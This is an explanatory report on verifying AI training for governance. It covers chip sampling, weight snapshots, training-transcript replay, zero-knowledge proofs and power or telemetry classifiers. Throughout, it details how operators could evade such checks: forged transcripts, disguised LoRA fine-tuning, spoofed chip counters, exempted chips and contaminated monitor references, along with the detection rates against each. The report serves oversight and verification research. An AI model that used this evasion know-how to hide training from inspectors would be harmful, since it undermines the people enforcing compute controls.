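Several operators could each contribute some of their chips to one training run, and a government could order its companies to do so. An audit of any one company would then find only a small share of its chips involved. Shavit proposes treating all the world's operators as one and sampling from the global stock of chips.

He estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, again with 90% probability. To allow for several years of growth, he assumed 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. The formula gives about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had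 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and Shavit considers it most plausible if operators bring the chips to a central site. Reading a whole rack at once would not save much work. Epoch AI describes NVIDIA's current racks as groups of 72 connected chips, and chips in one rack will often be working on the same job. Reading all 72 might therefore tell an inspector little more about the operator's other work than reading one.

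The number of inspections depends on the combined speed of all the chips. The estimate of 232,000 inspections a year assumes Shavit's 10 million fast chips, which are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. With Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, that stock would require about 154,000 inspections a year and 154 inspectors.

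Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips was about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That suggests a stock of about 31 million by mid-2026, which would take roughly 240,000 inspections. The stock has therefore already reached the size that Shavit assumed for some years ahead, and his estimate is still about right.

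According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of up to that size in the total would put the number of inspections between 160,000 and 360,000. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects the effect to be small. Its H100-equivalents compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Shavit uses 16-bit numbers, but this choice seldom changes the ratio between two chips' speeds.

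If capacity grew 2.6-fold again, catching the same run a year later would take more than 600,000 inspections. The number of inspections would stay constant if governments raised the threshold in step with the stock, and Shavit expects that inspectors will be able to catch runs near the frontier with few samples for the foreseeable future. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would become harder to enforce as the stock grew, as it does with a ledger. Every inspection count here doubles if the inspector wants to catch runs that only just reach the limit.

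### Finding the weights and pausing the job

The sampling formula assumes that each snapshot captures the model's weights. But the weights share a chip's memory with other data, including the intermediate results of training, and different training programs store the weights in different places. If the firmware hashed the wrong part of memory, the inspector could not use the record to identify the weights.

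Shavit suggests recording the region of memory that supposedly holds the weights, along with a copy of the program running on the chip. The inspector could later match that program to the operator's source code and work out how it uses memory. The makers of standard training libraries such as PyTorch could make this easier by having their software arrange memory in a way that is simple to check. Operators unwilling to show an inspector their source code would need a more complicated procedure that keeps it secret. Shavit does not choose between recording programs for later inspection and a more intrusive alternative, in which a server that the inspector trusts must approve every program before a chip can run it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone.

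Snapshots also slow down training. Chips in a large run work in step, so when one stops, the others may have to wait. Suppose a snapshot takes two seconds, about long enough to copy and hash the whole 80-gigabyte memory of an H100. On the 3,819-chip run, the firmware would take about 380 snapshots a day. If each one held up the entire job, the operator would lose about 13 minutes a day, or 0.9%. With 100,000 chips, the firmware would take 10,000 snapshots a day, and the operator would lose more than five and a half hours, or 23%. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. He adds that, in the history of arms control, the strictest verification measures have sometimes made countries less likely to comply.

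Real pauses could be shorter because the firmware needs to copy only the weights, but newer chips have more to copy. Each chip in NVIDIA's GB300 racks has about 288 gigabytes of memory.

The inspector could reduce the lost time by taking fewer snapshots. With one every hundred days per chip instead of one every ten, the 100,000-chip job would lose only about 2% of its time, but catching the 3,819-chip run would take about 230 inspections a month instead of 62. A server that the inspector trusts could also coordinate less frequent snapshots, but its signal would reach the chips through equipment that the operator controls, and Shavit has no solution to this.

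### Exempted chips

AI chips also do work that has no model weights to record, such as climate modeling. Shavit finds no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing something else. He also wants to exempt some chips used in education and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome. He concludes that, for now, operators would have to be allowed to run some chips without the recording firmware. The inspector could then say only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips the operator agreed to have monitored, and could press the operator to include more over time.

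A small exemption is enough to undermine the guarantee. At full speed, 1,000 exempted chips, or 1% of the operator's stock in the example, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 115 days, and 314 could complete it in a year. An inspector who wanted to rule out such a run would have to keep the exemption below 314 chips or find another way to check what the exempted chips were doing.

Inference is the easiest case, because the firmware can take snapshots of a finished model's weights and the inspector can check them in the same way. For scientific work, Shavit suggests that compilers could sign programs that do no training. Alternatively, every chip could occasionally save copies of its memory and code, and the inspector could later work out which ones came from training. Shavit also suggests limiting the connections of small research clusters, as Scher and Thiergart later proposed for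 groups of chips. The inspector would then need a way to confirm how the chips had been connected.

Recent measurements have not solved the problem of telling scientific computing apart from AI training. Kimpson computed a score from the current flowing into a chip to test whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. Hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Such a score can show that a chip is doing something other than its declared work, but it cannot distinguish a secret training run from a climate simulation.

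Chips sold before the firmware existed are another gap. Shavit expects them to matter less as newer chips outperform them. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold up to mid-2026 would make up about 15% of total capacity two years later. But those older chips would still have nearly the same absolute capacity, and 31 million H100-equivalents could in principle do 10²⁵ FLOP in a few minutes.

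### What later proposals changed

Scher and Thiergart also propose snapshots, but would not necessarily rely on the chip's own firmware to take them. They describe a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Researchers call this approach FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"). The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would help with those already sold. They also point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter the data center has less need to trust a record made inside a chip.

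Baker and colleagues replace occasional snapshots with continuous records. In one version of their scheme, software on the cluster certifies how many chip-hours each piece of work used, and the inspector uses the certificates for compute accounting. Every undeclared run then leaves some chip-hours unaccounted for, whereas under Shavit's scheme a run goes unnoticed if the sample misses it. Baker and colleagues also describe similar accounting that uses devices outside the chips, such as network taps, and so depends less on the chips' own security.

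Finding the weights is still difficult with certificates. Baker and colleagues warn that the software cannot assume that the data entering a cluster are the training data, or that the data leaving it are the finished model. But they also note that weights are involved in the exchanges chips use to combine their results during training, so the software may be able to look for them there.

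## How can an inspector check that a declared training run is the one that took place?

In Shavit's scheme, the operator has to explain each weight snapshot with a training transcript. The transcript must include the order of the training data, the random seed, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from various points in the run. Settings and data determine the weights almost completely, so a true transcript should lead to the snapshot the inspector holds. The inspector has to tell a true transcript from an invented one.

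Shavit gives four reasons why it is unworkable for an inspector to retrain the model from the transcript and compare the results. Retraining would take as much compute as the original run, which for Llama 3.1 405B means another 31 million chip-hours. The operator would probably refuse to hand over its data, weights and settings. Two runs of the same program gradually diverge. And a match might not prove that the transcript is genuine, because the operator may be able to construct a different transcript that leads to the same snapshot.

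Repeated runs of the same training drift apart because of rounding. A chip rounds the result of nearly every operation, so the sum of a long list of decimal numbers depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds them. A chip doing thousands of calculations at once does not always use the same order, and the differences accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the last. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Larger models often need several chips to share the work of each layer, and in that case the existing settings for a fixed order cut the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%.

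Chips also make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours in large data centers, which would mean between 310 and 3,100 errors in Meta's run. An inspector who finds a single mismatch therefore can't tell whether a chip failed or the operator lied.

### Repeating random segments

An inspector can avoid most of the cost by repeating only parts of the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out a way to do this for a different purpose, which was to let developers prove that they had trained a model they claimed to own. The developer saves a checkpoint every k training steps, along with the data and settings used in between. The checker confirms that the starting weights look random, then picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint, trains for k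 steps on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the recorded ones, W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance ε allows for rounding, so it depends on the hardware and on k. A checkpoint must also include the running averages that most training programs keep for each weight and use to set the size of its next adjustment.

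As with sampling chips, if a share x of the segments is false, an inspector who repeats n random segments will miss every false one with a probability of about (1 − x)ⁿ, provided n is a small fraction of the total. If a tenth of the transcript is false, repeating 22 segments gives a 90% chance of catching it. If 1% is false, the inspector needs about 230. If only one segment out of a thousand is false, the inspector has to repeat 900 of them for the same 90% chance. Sampling therefore works well against a transcript that misrepresents most of a run, but poorly against a small insertion, such as a short stretch of training on slanted conversations.

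Storage is a smaller obstacle. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, not counting the running averages. A hundred of them need 81 terabytes, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest compared with the storage large clusters already have.

By 2023, when Shavit wrote, other researchers had shown that they could produce false records that passed the original test. He described the existing methods as rules of thumb, with no proof that they were secure.

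### An operator that knows the true run

Proof-of-learning guards against an outsider who obtains a finished model and claims to have trained it. An inspector faces a harder task, which Shavit calls proof of training transcript, because the operator did train the model and wants to hide how. The operator can work from the true transcript when forging a record, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run itself cost, since paying double for a forbidden model could still be worthwhile.

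Shavit requires a good test to accept a true transcript with high probability and finish within some time J. Nobody working for less than some time F should be able to produce a transcript with substantially different data or settings that has more than a small chance of passing. The designer wants J as small as possible and F large enough to make cheating impractical. Shavit leaves finding such a test to future work, and proposes two rules that would make a false transcript harder to produce.

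Under one rule, the operator hashes its settings and batches of training data before training starts, and the chip's firmware logs the hash. The log shows that the operator committed to them before any snapshot of the weights was taken. To commit to a false transcript, the operator would have to choose one that ends at the right snapshot, but before training nobody knows what the weights will be or when the firmware will record them.

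The other rule is that the operator must generate the initial weights with a known program from a short seed, so that the inspector can regenerate them. Otherwise an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the inspector instead needs that model's hash and training transcript.

Advance commitment works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the answers it trains on during the run, so the operator cannot hash them beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the operator could instead commit to the random seeds and the scoring rule. The seeds and the weights at each step would then determine the answers, and a replay should reproduce them. If a second model does the scoring, the inspector also needs to know how the operator trained it. The researchers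 list all this as unsolved and recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. The company in the opening example could have used reinforcement learning to slant its chatbot, so this gap affects checks on small runs as well as large ones.

The inspector has one advantage, which is that an operator must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the inspector will run. Shavit compares this secrecy to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Even imperfect tests may deter an operator that can't be sure what they are.

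### Checking the data and the steps

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a faster check that uses less compute and relies on the behavior of the checkpoints. A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, so successive checkpoints carry traces of which data the program used and roughly when. However, finding traces of the declared data does not rule out the use of other data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared this method with their own system and found that it could not reliably detect training examples that the trainer had secretly added. An operator that wanted to slant a model during a declared run would add such examples.

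Recent systems return to replay and try to reduce the computation it requires. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The customer supplies the data and settings, and the company publishes a hash of the starting model.

AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass between neighboring blocks and the weights at the start and end of each block, and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks blocks at random to be checked in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. For each block, the enclave checks that the saved numbers match the hashes,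 recalculates the block, and confirms that the results agree within a tolerance. It reports to the customer only whether the block passed. The customer should choose the blocks after the company has sent all its hashes, because a company that can watch the checks during training may learn which blocks are safer to falsify.

Larger blocks slow training less but take longer to check. Jin and colleagues measured this on several models, including Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights:

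| Block size | Slowdown in training | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Rounding differences between the training chips and the enclave also grow with block size, though they stayed well within the tolerance in these tests. The slowdown on Llama 3.1 8B was 18% to 36%. In a long run, storage would be a bigger constraint than the slowdown. At these rates, a job with 100,000 examples would produce 9 to 15 terabytes of records, and pretraining uses far more data.

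If a company has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of detecting it. If it has altered only one, the chance is 1%. Customers can do better when they know what kind of change to look for. For example, all training data enter a model through its first layers, so a customer worried about substituted examples can check just the first block at every step. A regulator could do the checking instead, but because it does not supply the data, the company would have to deposit a hash of its dataset beforehand, and someone would still have to examine the dataset to judge whether it was acceptable. Jin and colleagues also do not consider attacks on the enclave itself.

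Liu and Sharma record every training step instead of every block. Their program writes a certificate, a chain of signed records that each depend on the ones before. Each record contains a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the model before and after the step. The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the much smaller result. It also replays a random 1% of the steps and adds the outcomes to the certificate. An undeclared change either shows up in the fingerprint or has to alter many weights, which makes it easier for a replay to detect. Anyone holding the certificate can ask whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

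Liu and Sharma's system took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory on a model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two H100s. They tested it by swapping, adding and removing training data, and it caught nearly every change of the size that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They also altered a model of 100 million weights while trying to preserve its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they report.

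These are the best results so far for checking a whole pretraining run, but the test models were small. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips, has 200 times as many weights as the largest of them. The system also replays only 1% of training steps, so it can miss brief changes. Replay alone would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, and there would need to be about 460 false steps for that chance to reach 99%.

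The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the program that writes it, which runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program, and they scramble its code to make that difficult. That may be enough for academic leaderboards, their intended use, but the assumption is a poor one for a government with unlimited access to its own machines. Their design also gives the checker the model's complete starting state. For a pretraining run this can be little more than a random seed, but for a fine-tuning run it is the company's finished model.

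### Proofs without replay

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it, so an inspector would not have to trust either the operator's software or a chipmaker. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs (2025)* describes such a proof for low-rank fine-tuning. An operator that swapped in a forbidden example, skipped an update or changed a setting would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof, and the inspector would learn nothing about the individual examples.

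Proving a training step can take thousands of times as long as running it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports measurements from November 2026 for LoRA on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one step took 38 seconds with a 64-token input and 253 seconds with a 2,048-token input, or about 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At the longer length, a job of 1,000 steps would take about 23 seconds to run and 70 hours to prove on the same chip. Checking each proof took another 12 to 40 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, a step at the longer length needed 56 gigabytes of memory, more than the smaller of the two chips tested had. Full training is harder to prove than LoRA because every weight changes. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards.

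The proofs also have two weaknesses as evidence. First, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing systems convert a model's decimal numbers to a fixed-point format before proving anything, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Second, the inspector usually learns how the training worked. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training method is in effect part of the public proof, though companies often treat it as a trade secret.

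In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the computation needed to prove the training itself by having the developer prove how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the auditor chooses the passages after the commitment, the developer cannot tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But the proof is not evidence of how the developer trained the model. A chatbot that favors one candidate only in certain conversations would pass unless the auditor chose passages of that kind.

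Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could still work for the largest runs if the operator proved only a random sample of training steps. The operator would commit to its model design, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout training, while a device on the network independently hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor could later pick any step and demand a proof that the declared procedure had produced those hashes. Each proof would also update a running total of FLOP, so a run that exceeded its declared limit would fail the check.

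Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order, and that a deployable prototype is about 36 months away. Neither figure comes from a working system. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the step that calculates how to adjust a full language model's weights in the number formats that chips actually use, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if this failed. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, such as Kimi K2.

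### The trusted cluster

Until cryptographic proofs take less computation, someone has to repeat part of the training using the operator's real data and weights. Shavit proposes doing this on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both the operator and the inspector trust and that has no outside connection.

The operator at first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. When the inspector wants to check it, the operator loads the data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster. Software there checks whether the files match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, and reports whether both checks succeeded. The inspector never sees the files, and the operator can't substitute different ones. Once the transcript has passed, the cluster can also test whether the run obeyed the rules by adding up the FLOP, searching the data for forbidden material such as code for cyberattacks,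 working out how much of the training used reinforcement learning, and measuring the finished model's abilities, including after a little extra fine-tuning.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach. Its main plan is to evaluate evidence in isolated environments, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

The cluster need not be large, but the weights of a 405-billion-weight model alone would fill the memory of 11 H100s. Repeating 1% of Meta's run would take about 310,000 chip-hours, or 13 days on 1,000 H100s, and repeating 0.1% would take 31 hours. The cluster's chips must also resemble the operator's closely enough to keep rounding differences within the tolerance. Shavit expects it will be difficult to keep such clusters compatible as operators change their hardware. He suggests that the inspector might instead ask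 the operator for extra details that only someone with the true transcript could supply, such as checkpoints that fall between two it has already reported. The operator could recompute these in its own data center, and the neutral machines would mainly keep the answers confidential.

### Runs that nobody declared

Even if every one of these checks works perfectly, the company in the opening example could submit a true transcript of the training it declared and fine-tune the chatbot on other chips the same night. Every replay would still succeed. Shavit makes the same point about hashed transcripts that companies publish voluntarily, which would not show that the companies hadn't also trained something else.

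To rule out another run, the inspector has to start from the chips and require an explanation for everything they did. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors demand a transcript for every snapshot they find, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* relies on compute accounting to show that an operator did not do something. In a ledger like the one for 100,000 chips, a verified transcript would confirm the FLOP of the declared run, but not whether the run needed all the hours declared for it or what the chips did during hours entered as idle or left unaccounted for.

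## Can power readings and chip telemetry tell training from other work?

To detect an undeclared training run, an inspector needs evidence of what the chips are doing hour by hour. Their power use may provide it, because training involves steps that inference does not.

Inference consists of forward passes, which predict the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then the weight update. The update leaves the most recognizable trace. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the current drops briefly during the update, probably because the chip is moving numbers in and out of memory and doing little arithmetic.

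Power use also rises and falls regularly during a large training run. The chips compute together, then exchange results before any of them can start the next step, and power use falls during the exchange. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports a warning from NERC, the North American grid reliability body, that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments and then climb back just as fast. Chips that serve customers don't follow a shared cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work changes constantly.

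### Counters on the chip

The easiest evidence to collect is telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own operation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain no weights, code or training data. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used makes the workload run at least 13 times slower.

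Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to NVIDIA's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idling. Average activity levels could not separate these categories. In a side experiment on an H100, 101 of 286 programs that did no training had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training. The researchers therefore cut the readings into short windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the windows.

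The forest classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It missed about 1% of the training and flagged about 3% of the other work as training. A forest fitted to recordings from eight of the nine chip models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, so an inspector might not need recordings from every kind of chip.

To test detection against an operator who hides training, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining a forest classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. When trained only on undisguised work, the classifier detected at most 18% of the training under each of four disguises. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. An inspector cannot expect to have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test trains the classifier without one family and then measures detection on that family. Average accuracy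 in this test was 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises whose designers could study the classifier's internals.

Results varied widely around this average. Five of the 20 families fell below 90%, and the hardest, LoRA fine-tuning disguised by someone who had the classifier, reached only 42.6%. LoRA trains relatively few parameters, so it leaves little to detect. The company in the opening example might well use LoRA to slant its chatbot, but it would need a copy of the inspector's classifier to be as hard to detect.

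Training spread over several chips was much easier to recognize, at 99.6% or better, because communication between the chips leaves its own traces. However, the experiments used at most eight chips in one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They also left out servers that answer many users at once, which are common in commercial data centers. The 3% false positive rate may therefore not hold in those data centers, where an inspector would most want to use the method.

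### Forged readings

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A chip passes its counters to software on the computer that houses it, and an operator who controls that computer can report numbers the chip never measured or play back readings from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can fix this. Rahman and Tajdari accept the point and assume future hardware that protects the counters from tampering. On the Manifund funding page for a follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman locates the weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries and in any operating system running alongside the AI work. The project adds sensors outside the chip, including microphones, a thermal camera and a current probe.

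The objection is weaker when the suspect is a cloud customer, because the cloud company owns the machine and reads the counters, and the customer controls only the programs it runs. Telemetry could help a cloud company notice a customer's undeclared training, even though it would be weak evidence about the company's own training.

A meter outside the machine can catch some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a smart plug and ran 49 programs. During ordinary work, the power drawn at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, so false readings from the chip would also have to match the plug's. The plug also exposed some of the disguises, because the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts under several of them, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The chip's own counters do not measure this increase.

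*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements for when an inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip. They infer a chip's activity from the timing and memory behavior of computations, without relying on the manufacturer's counters or on trusted firmware. The results are statistical hints that a chip is busy, which the paper presents as a complement to other checks.

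### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp took measurements outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable, onto the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second. The inspector would own the probe, and the operator could affect its readings only by changing what the chip did. Someone would need access to the building to fit a probe to each chip and guard it.

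The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a random forest to sort them into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The probe's very high sampling rate mattered little. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the forest was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 of the readings, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

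The researchers then added 680 recordings of training under four disguises. In three of four tests, a forest trained with examples of the other three disguises recognized the held-out one at least 99% of the time. The exception, as in the telemetry study, was LoRA fine-tuning disguised as inference, which the forest recognized 48% to 88% of the time across the 17 models.

The forest summarizes a whole recording, and the weight update took up only about 1% of each recording of disguised LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording the forest labels as inference for the short dip in current that an update leaves. Detection rose to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on the original recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back for testing. They also designed the rule for the disguise it caught, so a new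 disguise might need a new rule.

All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, so the same training would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a disguise would add roughly 12 to 70 million chip-hours to the 31 million that Meta used, so hiding from the probe would make the run easier to find through compute accounting. The secret fine-tune of the chatbot would grow from about 200 chip-hours to at most 650, which would still be too few to notice in the records of a large cluster.

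It is less certain whether a classifier from one laboratory works elsewhere. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings and tested them on his own recordings from another H200 setup with slower equipment. The forest trained on the disguises detected training in all three runs where training and inference shared a chip, but it also labeled every recording of a chip processing customers' prompts as training. The forest trained without the disguises mislabeled only 2.4% of those recordings but missed one of the three shared runs entirely. An inspector with both forests could not have known in advance which error to expect.

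### Learning only the declared work

A classifier has to generalize from the examples its designers thought of. Another approach is to describe one kind of work closely and measure how much other work differs from it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) does this with training as the reference. A model fitted only to power readings from Llama training placed Qwen training close to it, and placed inference and the training of an image classifier farther away. But an operator hiding training would try to make its power readings look different from the reference.

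Kimpson instead used the declared work as the reference. The operator states what a chip does, the inspector records the chip doing it, and a monitor flags anything that looks different. To pass unnoticed, hidden training must resemble the specific work the operator declared, which is harder than not resembling training. The inspector can build the monitor without examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson tested this on one H200, with 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings and a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The monitor scored each five-second window by how unusual it was compared with the reference, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold. He set the threshold with separate recordings of declared work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained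 training, including training under five kinds of disguise that were not used to develop it.

Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously on a day of recordings he had not used to design it. They contained 188 usable episodes of training during declared inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188, typically three seconds after the training began, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

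The monitor cannot tell training from other undeclared work. It reacted just as strongly to a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself show a violation.

The reference recording is the monitor's weak point. If it omits some declared work, the monitor raises false alarms that any inspector would notice. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Undeclared training during the recording is more dangerous, because the monitor then treats training as normal. It misses hidden runs and raises no alarms on honest work, so it appears to work perfectly. The same can happen by accident when the recordings used to set the threshold include work that the monitor's model lacks. In Kimpson's test of that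 mistake, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording, and should test the monitor on known training runs. The monitor that had failed by accident flagged 0.17% of ordinary training, while the sound one flagged 100%, so one test would have exposed the failure. A small amount of training in the reference is harder to find. In another experiment, the monitor still flagged ordinary training almost every time but missed training that shared the chip with inference, so the test runs need to be as hard to detect as the runs inspectors are worried about.

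Keeping the reference up to date would also take work. When Kimpson made a reference from about four minutes of recordings on one day, it flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days and 11% of the rest of that session. His main reference covered several days and was much steadier, but it described one small model. A company serving dozens of models under changing demand would have to declare and record all of that work. Kimpson's recordings also didn't include the disguised LoRA fine-tuning on which both classifiers performed worst.

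### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable, but the figure is for one chip. If 100,000 chips each had such a monitor, they would raise

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

If each alarm took an inspector one minute, about 190 inspectors would have to be working at any moment. The telemetry classifier would create more work if inspectors acted on every window it flagged. At 120 windows an hour per chip and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a cluster of about 100,000 chips doing no training would produce about 367,000 flagged windows an hour.

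Kimpson's rate is also very uncertain. The one alarm came while the chip was idle, and the test day included only 28 minutes of declared inference. The monitor raised no alarm during those 28 minutes, but so short a period is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips.

An inspector could reduce the load by looking for alarms that coincide. On idle chips the monitor spent at most about 0.1% of the time in alarm, so if false alarms on different chips were unrelated, no more than about 100 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at once. The run in Shavit's example uses 3,819 chips and would stand out. But false alarms may well be related, since thousands of chips run the same software and one update could change all their readings at once. A fine-tune on eight chips would not stand out either way.

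Sampling would also help. An inspector could put a probe on every chip but examine the recordings of only 62, chosen at random afterwards, as Shavit proposes for weight snapshots. Those 62 recordings would produce about seven alarms an hour and have roughly a 90% chance of including at least one from the 3,819-chip run. The operator must not learn beforehand which recordings the inspector will read.

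### The meter for a whole building

A meter on a data center's main supply produces one stream of readings instead of 100,000. It can show thousands of chips computing and pausing together, but not the brief dip in power during a weight update on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated readings, using the model of training power from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In each simulation, either one large training run or inference for customers dominated the load, while a few smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background.

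Their detector looks for a rhythm of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Overheated chips or congested networks lengthen the steps of a real run and make its rhythm drift, so the detector tracks the rhythm with a technique also used to search for gravitational waves. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found as few as 23% once the rhythm drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

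The researchers tried eight kinds of disguise, and only the strongest version of one hid most of the five-minute recordings. It hid 73% of them without slowing the chips. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the day. The disguise made learning less efficient, so a small model in a trial needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after careful tuning. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

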